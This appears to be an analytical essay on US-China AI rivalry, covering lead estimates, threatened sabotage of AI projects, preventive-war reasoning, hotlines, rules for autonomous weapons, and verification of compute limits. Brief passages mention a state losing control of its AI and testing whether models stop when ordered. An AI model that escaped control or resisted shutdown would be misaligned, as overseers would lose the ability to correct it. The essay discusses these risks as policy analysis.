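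Some critics doubt that the lead matters as much as Trump and Amodei assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and supply lines would still matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he adds, it is not obvious that the American government would still control it.

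The best evidence that a lead matters comes from hacking. The British government's tests showed that a newer model can take over a network that an older one could not. A government with sole access to the newer model would have had a large temporary advantage in attacking or repairing networks. This supports keeping the best models away from hostile hackers for a while, but it does not show that the leading country would win a war, let alone dominate the world permanently.

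### Does a lead leave room for caution?

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Suppose the lead is seven months and China's pace never changes. If American companies stop completely, the lead lasts seven months. At half speed it lasts 14 months, and at three-quarters speed 28. In each case American AI ends up seven months behind where it would have been. A country can spread this delay over a longer period, but it cannot make the delay longer than its lead without falling behind, unless something else changes.

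ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. The article adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private at first. The resulting gap of about nine months is still shorter than the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain, so his plan needs a bigger American lead or slower Chinese progress.

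ChinaTalk argues that if American AI laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would slow somewhat too, even without an agreement, because they learn so much from the American ones. They train models on the outputs of stronger American models, which is called distillation. They also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data after it has become cheaper. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would start learning from it six months later, so the gap might hardly change.

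Suppose China's pace falls by half as much as America's. When American companies work at half speed, Chinese ones work at three-quarters speed, and a seven-month lead lasts 28 months. That gives the Americans 14 extra months, instead of the seven they would get if China didn't slow down. This hope rests on rough estimates. ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, and researchers' figures vary widely.

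Export controls on chips are meant to provide the remaining time. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls so that American companies can slow down and still keep their lead. He also wants to stop smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres and the theft of models. According to Kumari, Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. His expectation has a sound basis, because the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this difference alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.

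But while blocking China's access to American technology widens the American lead, it also makes China's progress less dependent on America's. If Chinese laboratories could learn nothing from American models, they might fall 13 months behind but would then keep their pace when the Americans slowed down. The United States could give up about 13 months of progress before losing its lead, roughly as much as in the example where China still copied. Controls also encourage China to develop its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently.

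A lead over China does not reduce the competition between American companies. If OpenAI thinks Anthropic is two weeks behind, it would risk being overtaken if it used a seven-month national lead to slow down. To slow down together, the companies would need a common domestic rule, which Trump opposes. He says the United States is at least a year ahead, but he wants to protect that lead and has no plan to use any of it for caution. Under his policy, chip controls could lengthen the lead without making anyone more careful.

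They may also make an agreement with China harder. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of a disaster. Cutting that player's chip supply does not end the sprint. This is only a model, but it shows a weakness in Amodei's plan, which requires China to trust an agreement with a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

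### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could restrain each other without trusting each other. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

1. A state starts an AI project that could give it complete dominance over its rivals, perhaps even over their nuclear forces.
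2. The rivals see two ways to lose. The state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and dictate terms to them.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with secret operations that spoil the training of a model, go on to cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb the data centres.
4. The state expects the sabotage to succeed, so it does not try to win outright.

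Hendrycks and colleagues say the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the threats from causing a war, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

A state with a secure second-strike capability can wait, but a state that relies on sabotage has an incentive to strike first, because once its rival finishes building its AI it may be too late. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order.

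### When would an attack seem worthwhile?

In a preventive war, a government attacks because it expects to be much weaker later, even though its rival is not about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the pursuit of superintelligence alone could tempt rivals to act while they still can. They cite Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, who in the late 1940s favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons.

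The temptation depends on four things. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will gain a lasting advantage, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the cost of the attack, including retaliation. An attack seems worthwhile if:

*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*

The table gives some illustrative values. If the attack costs 15, it seems worthwhile only in the first case.

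| Situation | *q* | *s* | *L* | Expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival close to a lasting advantage | 40% | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Rival probably far from one | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 |
| Attack unlikely to work | 40% | 20% | 100 | 8 |
| Advantage limited or temporary | 40% | 50% | 30 | 6 |

A government would struggle to estimate *q*. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Companies may also keep their strongest models secret for months. The government might have little time to notice a breakthrough, because progress could speed up near the end as AI improves AI. In Gan's illustrative scenario, laboratories take about 15 months to get halfway to AI that surpasses human scientists, and only three more to get the rest of the way. Spies or inspectors could help,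 but a rival could use the same information that reassures it about a data centre to target that data centre for bombing.

Governments would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. A nuclear test is obvious, but AI models improve every few months, and nobody can point to the day when ordinary competition becomes a bid for dominance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A state that sets its red line too low will have to sabotage its rival constantly, but if it sets the line too high, it may act too late. Trump already says that the United States has a large lead and intends to keep it, which a nervous rival could count as crossing the line.

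Even a well-timed attack might fail. Suppose a country has five laboratories that could each reach superintelligence, and sabotage has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all five is then about 33%. Companies can also keep copies of their models in several places, and may resume work within weeks. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results for similar reasons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more.

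The size of *L* is the hardest question. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A country with better AI would also face rivals that already had nuclear weapons. It could not safely dictate terms to them unless it could find their submarines and launchers or intercept their missiles, and the technical studies suggest that submarines will stay hard to find for decades. But those studies cannot rule out inventions that nobody has thought of, and Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would produce many. An AI attack that disabled a country's power and communications could also give the attacker sweeping advantages without affecting any nuclear weapons.

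A rival's beliefs about the race may matter more than the truth. When Trump signed the accord, he said the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, has said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". Such remarks may be meant to encourage American companies, but a Chinese leader who believes them would put *L* close to 100 for China.

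Governments have usually held back from preventive attacks on powerful rivals. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Today both countries have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centres could cost far more than 15. Secret sabotage is a more likely danger, because the attacker can hope to deny it and, at a cost of 4, it would seem worthwhile in every row of the table. But a government that found foreign code in its AI laboratories could mistake spying for sabotage, as it could with any other intrusion. It might also blame a rival for a training run that failed by accident.

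## What could stop rival states from cutting safety?

A state can improve the safety of much of its military AI without a rival's help, and hotlines and rules of behaviour can stop some accidents from turning into wars. Slowing the race is harder, because each state would want proof that the other was slowing down too, and no two states have tried to provide such proof. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to warn each other of AI incidents. An American official also described an understanding that people should be involved in military decisions, but most of the details are undefined.

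The table orders the main remedies by how much trust they need, from least to most.

| Remedy | What a state has to trust | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps a state takes alone | Nothing | Errors in its own systems, and its fear of a first strike |
| Hotlines and notification | That the rival will answer and usually tell the truth | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Shared rules | That the rival will mostly obey them | Clashes between machines, and decisions made without people |
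| Sharing safety methods | That the rival will not use them to build more dangerous weapons | Accidents in the rival's systems |
| Verified limits | That inspections will catch cheats without helping spies | The pressure to rush |
| Paying a rival to leave the race | That the rival will stay out, and the leader will keep paying | A reckless attempt to catch up |

### Steps a state can take alone

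A state can require ground radar to confirm any satellite warning of an attack, run the radar and satellite systems on different software, and refuse to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone. It can also run its nuclear and conventional forces on separate networks, so that an intruder in one does not seem to threaten the other. In 2022, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

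States have most reason to improve safety on their own when a failure would mainly hurt them, as with the American submarine safety programme that followed the loss of the Thresher. Judging by Gan's model, acting alone does much less to reduce the pressure to rush.

When one state shows restraint first, a rival sometimes follows. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and take its bombers off alert. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar measures eight days later, faster than any treaty could have been agreed. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, which gave both leaders reason to secure those weapons anyway. The announcements also included no inspections, so nobody could check compliance, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its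 promises.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle would rule out software that launches nuclear missiles by itself, but not AI that detects attacks or advises a leader.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that this confirmed earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans and does not mention AI. Both governments also promised a relationship of "strategic stability", which here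 refers to their relations in general. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that they meant different things by the phrase.

Officials then discussed AI during trade talks in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, though diplomats had already met once about AI, in Geneva in 2024. The economic officials talked about early warnings of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US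 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent described a further understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself, but the second might allow this if a person had ordered the operation.

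VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but its account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May: talks on AI | Bessent mentioned them, but the fact sheet did not | The foreign ministry announced them |
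| September: incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: next dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| November: human control | People involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could matter in a crisis because researchers reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a runaway hacking program could argue it was not an SI incident.

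In September Trump refused to put on "brakes", but on 20 November he said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The version in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and that Putin said nobody would have to comply.

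Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the topics. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead.

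### Who answers, and what happens next?

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. It needs little trust because neither side wants a war over a mistake. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were going to help the ship, so Soviet officers who saw the planes on radar had an innocent explanation.

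A hotline only helps if both sides answer it. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Some Chinese strategists have compared crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, since the United States might send more patrols if it worried less about accidents.

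The September texts do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the line. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what would happen after an alert. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, offer a model for staffing the line. Officers there work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats, so they can handle routine notices without first reaching a minister.

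The content and timing of a message also matter. Suppose a government finds a rival's AI agent in its networks and thinks there is a 50% chance that the break-in was deliberate. The rival denies that it was. An innocent state would always deny this, and a guilty one would perhaps 90% of the time, so the denial lowers the chance only to 47%. Now suppose the rival also hands over complete records of what the agent did. If 90% of innocent states could produce convincing records but only 20% of guilty ones could fake them, the chance falls to about 17%.

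A warning is even more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy has no reason to send one. A channel would therefore work best if companies had to report such incidents to their own government within a day or so. Australia waited three months to hear about the break-in at its health insurance portal.

### Rules for machines that meet each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea. Soviet ships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in May 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Captains had to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also had to give notice of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit how many ships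 either navy could have or where they could sail. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

There is fairly good evidence that the agreement worked. Commonly cited American figures show serious incidents falling from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, even though the Soviet navy had grown. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, roughly 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without firing on each other. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because relations were terrible by 1983.

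The agreement could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. Similar rules have been less effective between the United States and China. They agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

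In 2021 CNAS proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement on the naval model. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet a rival's forces. States might mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, keep them out of the most sensitive areas, and agree on a signal that means "stay back". They could also limit how strongly the machines respond. If each side's weapons could answer an attack with at most 90% of the force used against them, then after each side had responded once, the force used would be at most 81% of the original attack's, and the fighting would die down.

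Each state could see some breaches of an agreement for itself. For example, it could tell that a drone boat came within 50 metres of its frigate without reading the boat's software. Machines of the same type also tend to behave alike, so one complaint could lead to a correction across a whole fleet. But a state that announces when its boats will open fire also tells its rival how far it can safely push them. And the threat of losing command can deter a captain from breaking the rules but can't deter a machine, so the agreement would have to hold commanders and designers responsible.

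### Declarations and United Nations talks

The wider agreements mostly cover practices that careful armed forces already say they follow. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for testing, trained operators, legal reviews and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage before the first countries signed up.

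Support from the largest powers has fallen at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed document, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while rivals did not.

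A group of countries has discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The group works by consensus, so any country can block a result. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. In November 2025, a committee of the General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the group to finish this work. The United States and Russia voted against it.

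A large majority of states could write a treaty without the states that oppose it, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But it has held up badly among states that fear a rival outside it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave in 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia rejected would probably have the same problem.

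Vague rules can still help an officer resist pressure, but they help less when time is short. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day takes part in every decision but may have little time to consider each one.

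### Should a state help its rival make AI safer?

In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war that destroyed both countries. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech without explaining how to build them. The Soviet Union later developed its own, though how much the speech contributed is unclear.

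Giving a rival a safety device takes more trust than sharing the idea behind it. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American-designed locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons, and American officials worried about revealing secrets of their own weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a state can pass on a simple safety idea in a conversation, but sharing a complex technology requires both states' engineers to work closely together.

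Governments can share much of their AI safety work without handing over a model. They can explain how to test whether a model stops when ordered to, or describe a type of failure they have found. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some tests are riskier to share. For example, engineers can use a good test of hacking ability to train a model that is better at hacking.

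A common objection is that armed forces will use AI more if it becomes safer. The nuclear locks had a similar effect to some extent, because they made it easier to justify keeping thousands of American weapons on allied soil. But if a new method cuts failures from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 10,000, accidents become more common only if use rises more than tenfold. Such a rise is unlikely for a nuclear warning system that already runs all day, but quite possible for drones, which an army might buy by the million once it trusts them.

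Making a weapon more reliable can also make it more threatening, as with software that finds missile launchers. Methods for detecting tampering, recording what a system did and switching it off are better to share, because they improve control without making an attack more effective.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

Limits on autonomous drones are harder to verify than limits on missiles. An inspector can count missiles, and a state needs months to build more. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, and its owner can convert one into the other with an update that takes minutes. Reading the code would not be enough to tell them apart, because it is hard to predict how a modern AI model will behave from the billions of numbers it consists of, and the inspector cannot be sure that every drone runs the version inspected. The inspection might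 also reveal flaws that a rival could exploit.

States have cheated on bans that lacked inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states could verify human control of weapons through records of individual attacks. The weapon's control station would save the video, the order and the identity of the person who gave it. It would calculate a digital fingerprint of this file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the fingerprint to an international body. If a rival later questioned the attack, the state that carried it out would produce the file, and inspectors would check that it matched the fingerprint. The state could not invent a record afterwards, but it could still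 fake one at the time. The record also would not show whether the person had thought about the decision.

### How inspectors could check computing power

Limits on training the most capable models may be easier to verify, because training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. A data centre with 100,000 of them uses roughly as much electricity as a small city, and few factories in the world can make the most advanced ones. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, set out a possible system in 2023. In outline, it would work like this:

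1. Chip makers register every advanced chip, and owners report where each one is.
2. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the part of the model it is working on.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the stored fingerprints.
4. The developer hands over training records that account for those fingerprints.
5. Inspectors repeat small parts of the training, in a place both sides trust, to check that the records are genuine.
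6. They add up the computing power used and compare it with the limit.

Randomly inspecting a small share of registered chips can expose a large secret project. If a state secretly uses 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden project, inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the project uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%, but a project that small is also much less likely to produce a leading model. Unregistered chips are a larger problem, since inspectors cannot sample smuggled chips or the output of a secret factory.

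States can sustain restraint much more easily when they detect cheating quickly. In the repeated version of the two-state game, where *D* is 50, suppose a state's rival would notice cheating within a year. The state then stays careful if it values each year at least 23% as much as the year before. If the rival needs three years, the threshold rises to 61%, because a cheating state keeps its advantage for longer before it loses the benefits of cooperation.

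A limit on computing power would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the same limit would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. The two countries would have to lower the limit regularly, either by renegotiating it each time or by agreeing on a formula in advance. The limit would not cover most weapons either, because a small chip in a drone can run a model trained long ago.

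Each side would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could contain features for tracking it or shutting it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials who fear American sabotage would be unlikely to welcome an American monitoring device in a Chinese data centre. The two countries could instead design the monitoring equipment together and let each side take random samples apart. Inspectors could also visit, as they did under New START, but they may learn more at a data centre than at a missile base, where they mainly count missiles.

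### Paying a rival to leave the race

Stafford and Trager's *IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposes that the leading state share knowledge with the lagging state if the lagging state gives up the race. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology, subject to the agency's inspections.

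Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the state behind values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at −300, and that it could win by deploying a system with a 15% risk of disaster. Deploying has an expected value of 40, which is more than the 20 it would get from losing, so it deploys. If the leader has the same values, its expected value when its rival deploys is −28. The leader could remove its rival's reason to deploy by sharing enough benefits to make losing worth more than 40 to the rival. Even if the leader gave up half the value of winning to do this, it would get 50 instead of −28.

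The bargain can fail if the knowledge the leader shares also makes deployment safer for the rival. If it helps the rival cut its risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, the rival can expect 80 from deploying, and an offer of 50 that would have kept it out of the race is no longer enough. This problem is worst when the rival is close behind, because it may need only a little help to finish. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

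The leading state could share products, such as new medicines or access to an AI model that runs on the leading state's own computers, instead of methods. This would do less to help a rival build a competing system. But the leading state may be unwilling to share even these products. According to CBS News, Trump said in September that a country in the lead should not "open it up" to others.

A rival would also have to believe that the benefits would continue after it had fallen too far behind to threaten anyone. A Chinese leader weighing an offer of access to American AI would remember that in June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide.
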